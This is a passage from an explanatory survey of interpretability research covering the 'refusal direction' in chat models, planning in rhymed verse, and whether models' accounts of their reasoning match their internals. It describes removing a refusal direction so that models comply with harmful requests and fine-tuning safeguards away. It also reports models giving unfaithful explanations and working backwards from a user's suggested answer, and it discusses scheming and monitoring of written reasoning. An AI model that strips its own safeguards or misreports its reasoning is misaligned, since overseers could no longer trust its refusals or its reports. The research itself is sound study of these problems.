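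A behavioural test could have answered much of this question. The tests by Vafa and colleagues, which use only sequences of moves, distinguished the coherent network from the incoherent one more sharply than the probes had.

The linear result settled a question that Olah and Wattenberg had disagreed about, at least for this network. Wattenberg had co-authored the 2022 paper by Li and colleagues, which concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". He later co-authored the paper reporting the linear code, which is close to a documented reversal. Watching the network play couldn't have settled the question, because a network that stored the board as black and white could make exactly the same moves.

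## The refusal direction: how safety training is represented inside chat models

Othello-GPT is a research toy. In a late 2023 dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, Nanda proposed that interpretability researchers try to explain behaviours that matter in practice, such as why chat models refuse requests, and then use the explanation to change the behaviour.

A chat model first learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it follows instructions but refuses harmful ones. For example, it will explain how to make a pie but not how to make a bomb.

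### What researchers already knew about safety training

Before anyone had found a simple mechanism for refusal, behavioural experiments had shown that safety training is shallow. In 2023, Yang and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues each undid the safety training of open models with cheap further fine-tuning. They had to change the models' weights, but could do so without understanding them.

The team that found the refusal direction first described it in an April 2024 post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They wrote that it was "already widely known" that people could cheaply fine-tune the safeguards away. They had a motive to say so, because they were defending their decision to publish, but the earlier papers support the claim.

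In *Refusal mechanisms*, a post from December 2023, Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso called the mechanism behind refusal poorly understood. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model pairs of requests that differed in one word, such as "bomb" and "pie", and copied activations from its run on the harmful request into its run on the harmless one. Activations from six attention heads were enough to make the model hedge or refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked how to make a teddy bear, it declined to help with making "a teddy bear or any other living being".

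The model still identified the request as being about a teddy bear, so Arditi and Obeso suggested that it represents a task and the task's harmfulness separately. They also found that the six heads were sufficient for refusal but not necessary, so other pathways could also trigger it. They planned to look next for a more detailed circuit.

*Forbidden Facts* (2023), also from that month, gave more reason to expect a complicated mechanism. Researchers told Llama 2 to complete a factual statement without saying the correct answer. They divided the model into 1,057 components and needed 41 of them to reproduce its suppression of the answer reliably. The 41 were fairly varied, and many relied on faulty rules of thumb.

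### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, including Gurnee and Nanda, first looked for a refusal circuit. The standard methods gave them a rough outline but little insight, so they looked for a feature instead. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), they reported that one direction largely governs refusal in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

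They found the direction by the same kind of subtraction that gives a direction for French:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

The harmful requests cover many subjects, so what is peculiar to malware or to fraud should mostly average out.

To test whether this direction influences refusal, the team added it to the models' activations on 128 harmless instructions, at about the strength it has on harmful ones. The models began to refuse. When asked for five books on machine learning, Gemma 7B replied that providing the list would be unethical. When the team instead prevented the models from representing this direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

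The team called the first of these results unsurprising. Andy Zou and colleagues had already added a harmfulness direction to another model, Vicuna 13B, in 2023, which raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. After a discussion in the comments, the team added a related work section to the April post to make clear which of its findings were new. The new findings were mainly the converse result and the range of models in which both results held.

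They called r the refusal direction for convenience and made no claim about what it represents, which might be "harm", "danger" or something people can't interpret.

### Harmful requests and refused requests

The harmful requests used to compute r are mostly ones that models refuse, so the subtraction can't show whether r represents harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025) separated the two by studying a model's mistakes. Chat models sometimes refuse a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, like one about how to "kill" the lights in a room, and sometimes comply with a harmful one.

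Researchers recorded activations at two points in the prompt, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the last token of the user's request, activations for harmless requests that the models wrongly refused resembled those for other harmless requests, and activations for harmful requests that they wrongly accepted resembled those for other harmful requests. After the fixed markers that chat software inserts between the request and the reply, activations grouped mainly by whether the model was going to refuse.

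Subtracting means at the first point gives a harmfulness direction, and at the second a refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged only about 0.1 in Llama 2. A similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. For comparison, activations on refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction.

Both directions can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%, though the harmfulness direction was much weaker in the other two models. To distinguish the two directions, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model was told to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The table shows the typical results for harmless requests.

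| Direction added | Request alone | Request followed by the question |
|---|---|---|
| None | Complies | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Refuses | "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Refuses | "No" |

The harmfulness result is the more convincing of the two. If that direction only made the model more negative, the answer would have stayed "No". The refusal result is harder to interpret, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word that pushing the model towards refusal would probably make more likely. The direction might therefore have changed the model's judgement of harm without changing its answer.

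Some of this separation had been visible earlier. According to the April 2024 post, Zou's harmfulness directions could still be used to identify harmful requests accurately when a jailbreak had stopped the model from refusing them. Zhao and colleagues found the same for some jailbreaks. They also found that others, which rely on persuasion, could make a model represent a harmful request as harmless.

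They also examined a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It began to comply, but its internal assessment of how harmful the requests were hardly changed. This is the most direct link between the findings about model internals and the older belief that safety training is shallow. They suggest that such fine-tuning mostly affects the style of the response. But they report that the refusal representation also hardly changed, so it is unclear where in the model the fine-tuning acts.

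A detector based on the harmfulness representation correctly classified 79–100% of the harmless requests that the three models had wrongly refused, compared with 50–84% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to screen requests. On harmful requests that the models had accepted, the detector was more accurate than Llama Guard 3 for two of the models and slightly less accurate for the third.

### Several directions and cones of them

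Subtracting one average from another always gives a single vector, so this method can show that one direction is enough to control refusal but can't rule out others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for more such directions using gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation used to train networks.

They found regions of refusal directions, which they call concept cones. A two-dimensional cone is built from two vectors at right angles, b₁ and b₂, and contains every combination λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ where λ₁ and λ₂ are non-negative and not both zero. Larger cones use more vectors. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones with up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal. Control became less reliable as they added dimensions, especially in smaller models. Larger models may have room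 for more such directions because their residual streams have more dimensions, with 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. Changing an activation along one direction doesn't change its component along the other at that layer, but later layers mix the two. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the original one, yet intervening on either weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that removing one direction leave the expression of the other unchanged at every layer examined. They found several refusal directions that nearly met this standard.

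The team concluded that several independent mechanisms control refusal. They acknowledged that they had trained all the directions to produce the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also acknowledged that they may have missed other regions. Their test measures how the directions affect one another, so two directions could pass it and still feed into the same decision later in the network.

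### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests that aren't dangerous. They may say that they can't see an image, that a question is too vague or that they have no body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (February 2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 sets of requests. Six sets concerned safety or content policy, two concerned things a model can't do, two contained incomplete or unanswerable questions, and one contained harmless requests that sound harmful.

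The directions differed considerably. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4–0.6, and some were nearly at right angles. The directions for safety refusals tended to be more similar to one another than to those for refusals due to inability or missing information.

Yet adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma's activations had almost the same effect. The test set contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. With a direction added, the model refused 92–100% of the harmful requests and 93–100% of the harmless ones. Rates so close to 100% could hide differences between the directions, but Joad and colleagues also tried weaker settings and saw broadly the same trade-off.

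The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which left refusal rates roughly unchanged, at 50% for harmful requests and 47% for harmless ones. The directions also differed more in the opposite kind of test, where refusals of vague or impossible requests depended much less on the safety direction than refusals of harmful requests did.

The directions differed mainly in how the model worded its refusal. Directions derived from requests that treat the model as a person led it to emphasise that it isn't human. Those derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions produced moral judgements.

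The researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to investigate why such different directions have such similar effects. They found a small set of latents that were active across the 11 kinds of refusal, and many more that were specific to one or a few kinds. Adding a direction averaged from ten refusal latents also made the models refuse more, while random latents had much weaker effects. Nanda still recommends SAEs for this kind of work, since the researchers didn't have to know in advance what the shared latents would represent. But they read the latents only just before the reply, so they may have missed representations of harmfulness formed earlier, and all three of their models had 7–9 billion parameters.

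### How one direction can be enough when there are many

A two-dimensional example shows how these findings fit together. Suppose a model's activation on a request is a pair of numbers (x, y), where x is high for dangerous requests and y is high for requests the model can't fulfil. Later layers add the two numbers, and the model refuses if the total is more than 3. An ordinary harmless request is at (1, 1), with a total of 2.

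Suppose dangerous requests average (4, 1) and a harmless request is at (1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (3, 0). Adding this direction alone to the harmless request raises the sum of its coordinates from 2 to 5, so the model refuses. But starting from impossible requests, which average (1, 4), gives the direction (0, 3), which is at right angles to the first and works just as well.

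| Vector added to (1, 1) | Result | Total | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (4, 1) | 5 | Yes |
| (0, 3) | (1, 4) | 5 | Yes |
| (2.4, 0.6) | (3.4, 1.6) | 5 | Yes |
| (0.6, 2.4) | (1.6, 3.4) | 5 | Yes |
| (3, −3) | (4, −2) | 2 | No |

Whether the model refuses depends on the total x + y. Adding either (2.4, 0.6) or (0.6, 2.4) raises this total by 3, and the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.47, within the range that Joad and colleagues typically found. Every nonzero vector with no negative components raises the total, so these vectors form a two-dimensional cone like those of Wollschläger and colleagues. The wording of the refusal could depend on which of x and y is larger, with a high x leading to a warning about danger and a high y to an apology for being unable to help.

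The sketch also explains why the 11 directions look more alike when researchers add them. Raising x or y can push the total over the threshold, but a refusal caused by a high y doesn't depend on x. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction would belong to an earlier step, in which the model's assessment of the request raises x.

Real models may not compute a single total, and their later layers do far more than add. Still, a commenter on the December 2023 post suggested a similar account, in which a model triggers refusal by summing a variety of features and the six heads might represent different subcategories of harm. Such a comment is easy to pick out afterwards, as Fischhoff warned, but it shows that somebody found an account with many parts plausible before the one-direction result appeared.

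### What changed and what survived

Later studies have confirmed that adding a single, easily computed direction can make many open chat models refuse. They have also shown that other directions can do the same, and that refusing a request is different from representing it as harmful. The original team never claimed to know what the direction represented, so this distinction mostly corrects later work that treated the direction as a measure of harmfulness. The evidence comes from open models, most of them fairly small, and the team warned in its April 2024 post that the pattern might not hold in larger models or after different training.

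The refusal direction confirmed the belief that safety training is shallow. Fine-tuning experiments had already established this without explaining anything inside the model, much as Charbel-Raphaël would have predicted. The finding also added a mechanism for refusal, which no behavioural experiment could have shown, and it was much simpler than the search for a circuit had suggested. Researchers later found similarly simple controls for emergent misalignment.

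Finding the refusal direction also reduced confusion, because people could now predict the effect of adding a vector to a model's activations and ask how many directions control refusal. A behavioural test might have partly separated harmfulness from refusal, since anyone can ask a model whether a request it has just refused is harmful, but the answer might not reflect what caused the refusal.

The best evidence that Arditi and Obeso changed their minds is that they changed their method. They had expected to refine a circuit and ended up with a vector. In a footnote to the April post, the team wrote that their trouble with circuits "perhaps in retrospect makes sense", because fine-tuning seems to adjust existing mechanisms more than it builds new circuits. Their December plans show that this wasn't obvious to them beforehand.

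Nanda later wrote in a review of the post that he hadn't thought the paper was important, because he considered it "standard wisdom" that most concepts are single directions. He says he was wrong about that. The paper became one of the most influential he has supervised, partly because the idea was new to many readers. He had also assumed the technique would get little use because fine-tuning could already remove safeguards, but it proved popular with users of open models. Both mistakes were about how other people would respond to the finding, so they don't show that he had expected refusal to be complicated.

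## Planning ahead in rhymed verse

What the researchers expected is recorded more clearly for rhyme than for the refusal direction, where readers have to piece it together from a plan and a footnote. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, published with the results in March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that it had "set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead" in poetry, but found that the model did.

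A language model outputs one token at a time, and it could write the second line of a couplet in two obvious ways. It could improvise, writing whatever makes sense and looking for a rhyme only near the end of the line, or it could choose the end word first and write a line that leads to it. The team guessed that the model improvised, and expected to see two parallel paths inside it, one making sure that the last word made sense and the other making sure that it rhymed.

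### What an attribution graph is

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The paper used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps between a prompt and one output token.

To make one, they first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using sparsely active features instead of neurons. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

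For each prompt, the researchers build a substitute model in which these features replace the MLP neurons. They copy the attention patterns from the real model and add correction terms wherever the substitute's activations differ from the real ones. They can then calculate how much each active feature directly raises or lowers every later feature and the output. These influences are the edges of the graph, and the features are its nodes. The researchers trace back from the output token, discard whatever has little influence on it, and group and label the remaining features by hand.

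The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about Claude and test it by changing features in Claude itself. They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Because the graph takes the attention patterns as given, it doesn't show why the model attends to one word rather than another. Analyzing even a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person a few hours.

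### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt contained a request for a rhyming couplet and the couplet's first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Tracing back from "rabbit", the team found that important parts of the circuit were on the newline token after "grab it", before Claude had written any of the second line. Features on the word "it" activated features for rhyming with that sound, and these activated features for two candidate end words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then fed into features that promoted saying "rabbit" just before the end of the line.

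The team tested this by changing the features on the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they injected a "green" feature found in a different poem, Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each of the other tokens in turn, but only the change at the line break affected the last word.

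A model could store an end word early but not use it until the end of the line. To check, the researchers made a second graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features contributed to "like" through features for comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". When the researchers let Claude rewrite the whole line, sampling 500 versions per experiment, the sentence structure changed to fit the new ending.

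The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In a poem that began "There once was a bot named Claude", one altered line was "Who loved to chat like a rabbit".

The 70% figure measures how Claude responds to a plan that researchers inserted, not how often it plans on its own. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it investigated. It couldn't tell whether Claude improvised the rest or planned words for which the transcoder had no features.

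### How surprising was it?

The team published its statement about what it had expected on the same day as its results, so the statement is a recollection, not a forecast. People seldom misremember having been wrong, which makes the recollection more credible. But a surprising result makes a better announcement, so the team also had an incentive to overstate its surprise.

Jermyn, a member of the team, posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong that day. One reader was shocked that the researchers had ever doubted that models plan rhymes ahead. The reader argued that models had been writing verse since at least GPT-2, and that verse of that quality hardly seemed possible without anticipating the rhyme by a few tokens.

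A member of the team answered that they hadn't really doubted that models plan in general. They had several hypotheses for this case, and planning didn't look like the best one until they saw the evidence. The team member added that mechanisms often surprise the team and then look obvious. When the team first saw latents for the word "the" in particular contexts, they suspected a bug, and they took a while to work out why such latents would be useful to a model.

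This is much milder than the announcement. It describes people who changed their minds about how Claude writes a couplet, but much less so about what language models can do.

The shocked reader's view wasn't universal either. An earlier essay on the same forum had looked for signs that GPT-3 and GPT-4 think ahead and found no clear ones. In one poem by GPT-3, a line ends in "true" and the next in "with you". The writer argued that GPT-3 could have written "with" without an end word in mind, even though few words that rhyme with "true" can follow it. Lines that come after "true" often end in "you", so they also tend to contain words that lead up to "you", and a model could learn that correlation. The writer also noticed that the second word of a rhyming pair usually suited the poem less well than the first, as if the model hadn't chosen them together. And GPT-4 reliably failed to unscramble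 "broke he saw the" into "he broke the saw", a task in which one wrong early word makes the sentence impossible to finish. The writer thanks Jermyn for his comments, so at least one member of Anthropic's team knew the case against planning.

Research on activations had left the question open too. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used the activations for a single token in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to predict what the model would output several tokens later. At some layers the predictions were right more than 48% of the time. But activations can contain hints about later words without the model planning for them. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes pre-caching, in which the model computes something because it will be useful later, from "breadcrumbs", in which whatever helps with the next token also happens to help with later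 ones. A transformer trained on artificial data that rewarded pre-caching learned to do it. On ordinary text, breadcrumbs explained the results better, though pre-caching became more important as models grew.

So the question was open, and the experiment came close to settling it for this one model. The experiment is also a fairly good answer to Charbel-Raphaël, because reading more poems wouldn't have helped the shocked reader and the essay's writer agree. Both had looked at verse written by language models, and one thought it obviously required planning while the other thought it didn't.

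### A stricter definition

Another reader asked whether the mechanism was specific to poetry. The reply was a guess that models plan this way in many kinds of text. For example, choosing correctly between "a" and "an" requires anticipating the word that follows.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested that example. Ameisen had worked on the Claude study. They say that a model engages in latent planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

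- The representation causes the model to produce that word. They call this forward planning.
- It also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it. They call this backward planning.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it processes "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from outputting "Austin". This is still not planning in their sense, because the model would have output "is" without that representation. Predicting later tokens from a model's activations doesn't establish either condition, because the model may not use that information.

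One study tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an", because "accountant" follows it. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. The largest model had features for "accountant" that were active before it produced the article, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely. In the mid-sized models, which often chose the wrong article, multiplying the same kind of features by five made them choose "an" far more often.

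Hanna and Ameisen used a second task to address the possibility that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case choosing "an" would involve no more planning than starting a long word. In this task, the model has to say how many dogs remain, so it must choose "is" or "are" before writing the number. The models had planning features here too, although "is 1" is unlikely to be a single unit. Some of the smaller models could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

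The researchers collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model write the second line. Couplets were harder, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. In the larger models, the graphs looked much more like improvisation than Claude's did. These models write most of the line with little planning. Near the end, features for "this line is about to finish" become active and direct the models' attention back to the end of the first line, where they get the sound they have to match.

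To test for planning directly, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted the rhyme features from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the altered and the original lines, then asked the model to finish them while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the altered lines had been leading up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after them, but the rate was about the same for both sets of lines.

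The researchers conclude that even large models, here meaning those with 14 billion parameters, seldom plan far ahead. They did find occasional features that prepare a short phrase, such as one for "night" that is active before the model writes "in the night".

### A cheaper test on 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), including Nanda, reached a more generous conclusion in *What's the Plan?*. They objected that the Claude study rested on a few persuasive examples from a model whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Instead of a transcoder, they used the same kind of subtraction that gives a refusal direction. They computed the difference between the activations at the end of 85 first lines that rhyme with "pain", for example, and those at the end of 85 that rhyme with "sick". Then they added 1.5 times that difference at a single token while the model read a new line. They did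 this for ten rhyme families in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The computing cost $600–800, according to Maar's project page on the funding site Manifund.

In nearly all the models, the steered rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme normally did. Steering also changed the middle of the line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

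They also ran a test that needs no access to activations. They took a finished second line, removed its last word, and asked the model to complete it without showing it the first line. In every model, the completion belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the words in the middle had led towards the rhyme. This doesn't answer the objection in the LessWrong essay, though, because a model that had only learned which words tend to come before "you" would also pass the test.

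Maar and colleagues also steered models at the end of a question towards a different answer, for instance from "eye" to "heart". In all 23 models, the share of "a" and "an" in the replies shifted towards the article that fits the new answer. They call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

Both studies included Qwen models, so the disagreement about backward planning probably comes from differences between the tests. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, where the model could still look up the rhyme, which may have hidden any help from the middle of the line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line so that even a small amount of preparation would be visible.

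### What an edit to the last word can show

A more serious problem with steering at the last word of the first line is that it can change the rhyme even if the model doesn't plan. If the model simply looks back for the sound when it needs a rhyme, and researchers have edited the activations on "pain" to resemble those on "sick", it will find "sick". The edit has then done little more than change the prompt. The line break is a better place to steer because it has no sound of its own. If an edit there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved the information there and be using it.

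In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions in 14 open models. They ran each model on pairs of first lines, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activations at one token from the second run into the first and counted how often the model's next line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results for four of the models, and each figure is based on 100 lines.

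| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the line break to produce the rhyme. In its early layers, replacing the last word changed the rhyme, but from around layer 30, replacing the line break changed it instead. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Probes could read the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest models of all three families, so Qwen and Llama had the information at that position but didn't use it. Sharkey and colleagues warned that probes can detect information a model doesn't use.

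Maar and colleagues had also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B, and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Size alone can't explain which models show the effect, since a 9-billion-parameter model does and a 70-billion-parameter one doesn't. The edits in these studies also carried a rhyming sound, such as "-ight", while the features in Claude stood for particular words, such as "rabbit". A rhyming sound is a less specific plan because many words can fit it.

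Smaller models seem to improvise their rhymes. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no feature that both represented "habit" in advance and influenced the words before it. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the line-break result in four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word's features at the line break made the new line start with that word in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Replacing all the activations there changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he replaced nothing. Jacopin thinks this limits where the Claude result applies but does not refute it. His models were far smaller than Haiku, and his method of finding features favoured those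 that make a model output a word immediately.

The original finding has therefore survived as a claim about some models. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check it on Claude itself.

### A few words ahead and many steps ahead

In all of these experiments, the goal is a rhyming word a short distance ahead. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break. The first line determines what the rhyming word must sound like, and the goal no longer matters once the second line is finished.

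Planning in code is a little more substantial. Nainani and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for a function to compute tetrahedral numbers, and it answered with the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. A feature for the "2" in (n + 2) was already influencing the model when it chose the opening bracket. When they suppressed that feature, the model switched to a different method and failed the tests. So a planned token can decide which algorithm a model uses, though the plan here covered only one line of one function. The model improvised on other tasks of the same kind.

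Alignment researchers worry about scheming, in which a model pursues a secret goal while appearing to cooperate, over many more steps than it takes to plan a rhyme. A representation of "rabbit" that lasts for half a dozen words is hardly evidence that a model has such goals or could keep to one. Long-term planning also doesn't require the ability to hold a plan internally, because a model that writes out its reasoning can write down a plan and read it back.

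Hanna and Ameisen point out that researchers have caught models scheming, in experiments designed to induce it, by reading the models' written reasoning. If a model could do the same planning in its activations, its written reasoning would reveal less of it. They saw little complex planning of this kind in Qwen-3, but what they did see increased with scale, and they think it deserves monitoring.

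The rhyme result also bears on a more modest idea for making models safer. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* suggests training myopic models, in which every computation serves only the next token, because they might be easier to understand. This would be attractive if ordinary models were already nearly myopic and would lose little performance. Claude's "rabbit" features are evidence that at least one commercial model was not close to myopic.

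Finding a long-term goal with an attribution graph would be harder than finding a rhyme. The graph for the couplet traces back from the word "rabbit", but a hidden goal may influence thousands of tokens without producing any single token that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing back instead from a direction in the activations that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. They note that hardly anyone has tried this.

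## Do models' accounts of themselves match what happens inside?

If researchers could trust a model's answers about its goals, they would have less need to search its activations for hidden ones. Chat models readily explain how they reached a conclusion, usually plausibly, but they learn to do this from text in which people explain themselves. Their explanations may therefore only imitate what a person would have said.

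### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues, who found the planned rhymes, also made an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. It shows two parallel paths. In the path that estimates the size of the sum, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, which deals only with last digits, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.

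The model needs both paths to get the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 92 leads to 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the standard school method, but the graph has no carrying step, and the rough estimate does that job instead. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way to do it without writing anything down.

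Behavioural experiments had already shown that a model's stated reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't describe what produced the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and had them reason step by step. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and wrote reasoning that supported that choice without mentioning the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks.

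This test works when researchers can plant a cue, watch the answer change and find that the explanation doesn't mention the cue. It shows that the explanation leaves something out, but not what the model did instead. With 36 + 59 there is no cue to plant, and the carrying method and the estimate-based method both give the right answer. Even a wrong answer might not have shown which one Claude used, because forgetting to carry would give 85, and so would an estimate about ten too low.

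Lindsey and colleagues also traced a case closer to Turpin's. A user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and said they had got 4. Claude couldn't easily work out the cosine, but it wrote that the value was about 0.8, which leads to 4. The graph showed that Claude had got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer, a kind of process that Turpin and colleagues could infer but not trace step by step.

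The addition result confirmed an existing distrust of models' explanations and added a mechanism, but it didn't overturn a stated view about how models add. Anthropic mentions a memorised table of sums and the school method as possibilities, without reporting that anyone had expected either. The evidence also comes from a single small model.

### Inserting a concept and asking about it

A model that gives a false account of its arithmetic might still have some access to its own internal states. Conversation alone can't show whether it does, because an invented report can read the same as an accurate one. Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by choosing the internal state himself. Anthropic first published these experiments in October 2025. Lindsey had also led the addition study.

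He first found a direction for a concept by the usual subtraction, comparing a request to talk about that concept with requests about many other words. He then told the model that researchers could insert thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one and what the thought was about. He added the direction while the model was running in some trials, and added nothing in the control trials. When he inserted the direction for text in capital letters, Claude reported a thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

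Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and correctly named the inserted concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. With a weaker insertion the model usually detected nothing, and with a stronger one its answers became confused. The public Claude models almost never reported an insertion in the control trials, where nothing had been inserted.

Adding a "volcano" direction makes a model more likely to write "volcano" whatever the question, so naming the concept doesn't by itself show that the model detected the insertion. But in the successful trials, the model reported noticing something before it had written the concept's name, so it couldn't have inferred the insertion by reading its own answer. Lindsey also checked whether insertions simply made the model agree with everything, and found that it still said no to unrelated questions whose correct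 answer was no.

If the model detects only 20% of insertions, its denials are almost no evidence that nothing was inserted, even if it never raises a false alarm. Suppose 100 of 200 trials contain an insertion. The model reports 20 of the insertions and denies noticing anything in the other 180 trials, 80 of which contain one. Its "yes" answers are reliable, but a "no" lowers the chance of an insertion only from 50% to 44%.

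In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually said it was an accident. When he had also inserted the "bread" direction into the activations before that point, the model more often said it had meant to write the word and made up a false reason for doing so. The written conversation was the same both times, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier activations.

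### Noticing that something is wrong

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* objected that the experiments show models detecting an external signal, which is not the same as introspection. Nobody inserts directions into a model during ordinary use. A person who notices a sudden noise in one ear has detected something real, but that is little reason to believe her account of how she chose her career.

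Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, give this objection some support. They reproduced the detection result in large open models, but found that a model can detect that something unusual has happened without being able to identify it. When the models name the wrong concept, they tend to name something common and concrete, such as an apple. The models also need fewer tokens to detect an insertion than to name the right concept. This suggests that a model first detects a disturbance and then identifies it, and that the identification is less reliable.

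Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report moderate detection rates and no false positives across a variety of prompts. The ability was strongest when the model was acting as the assistant that its later training had produced, so they attribute it mostly to that training rather than to the initial training on text. Lindsey is a co-author, so this study is less independent than Lederman and Mahowald's.

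Training can also produce the behaviour directly. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that learned to report brief insertions and then correctly named a concept, "volcano", that was not in that training. Developers could perhaps use such training to make models more transparent. But a model may report insertions well because it was trained on that one task, so its success doesn't guarantee general self-knowledge.

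Of the findings in this section, Lindsey's faced the clearest opposing view, that a model's statements about its internal states are always just imitation of how people talk. That view now looks wrong for at least some models in some conditions. His results fit well with the weaker view that such statements are usually unreliable, and he himself describes the ability as highly unreliable and dependent on context. Without named people who changed their minds, the result is closer to settling a narrow question than to reversing what researchers believed.

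### The words a model is ready to say

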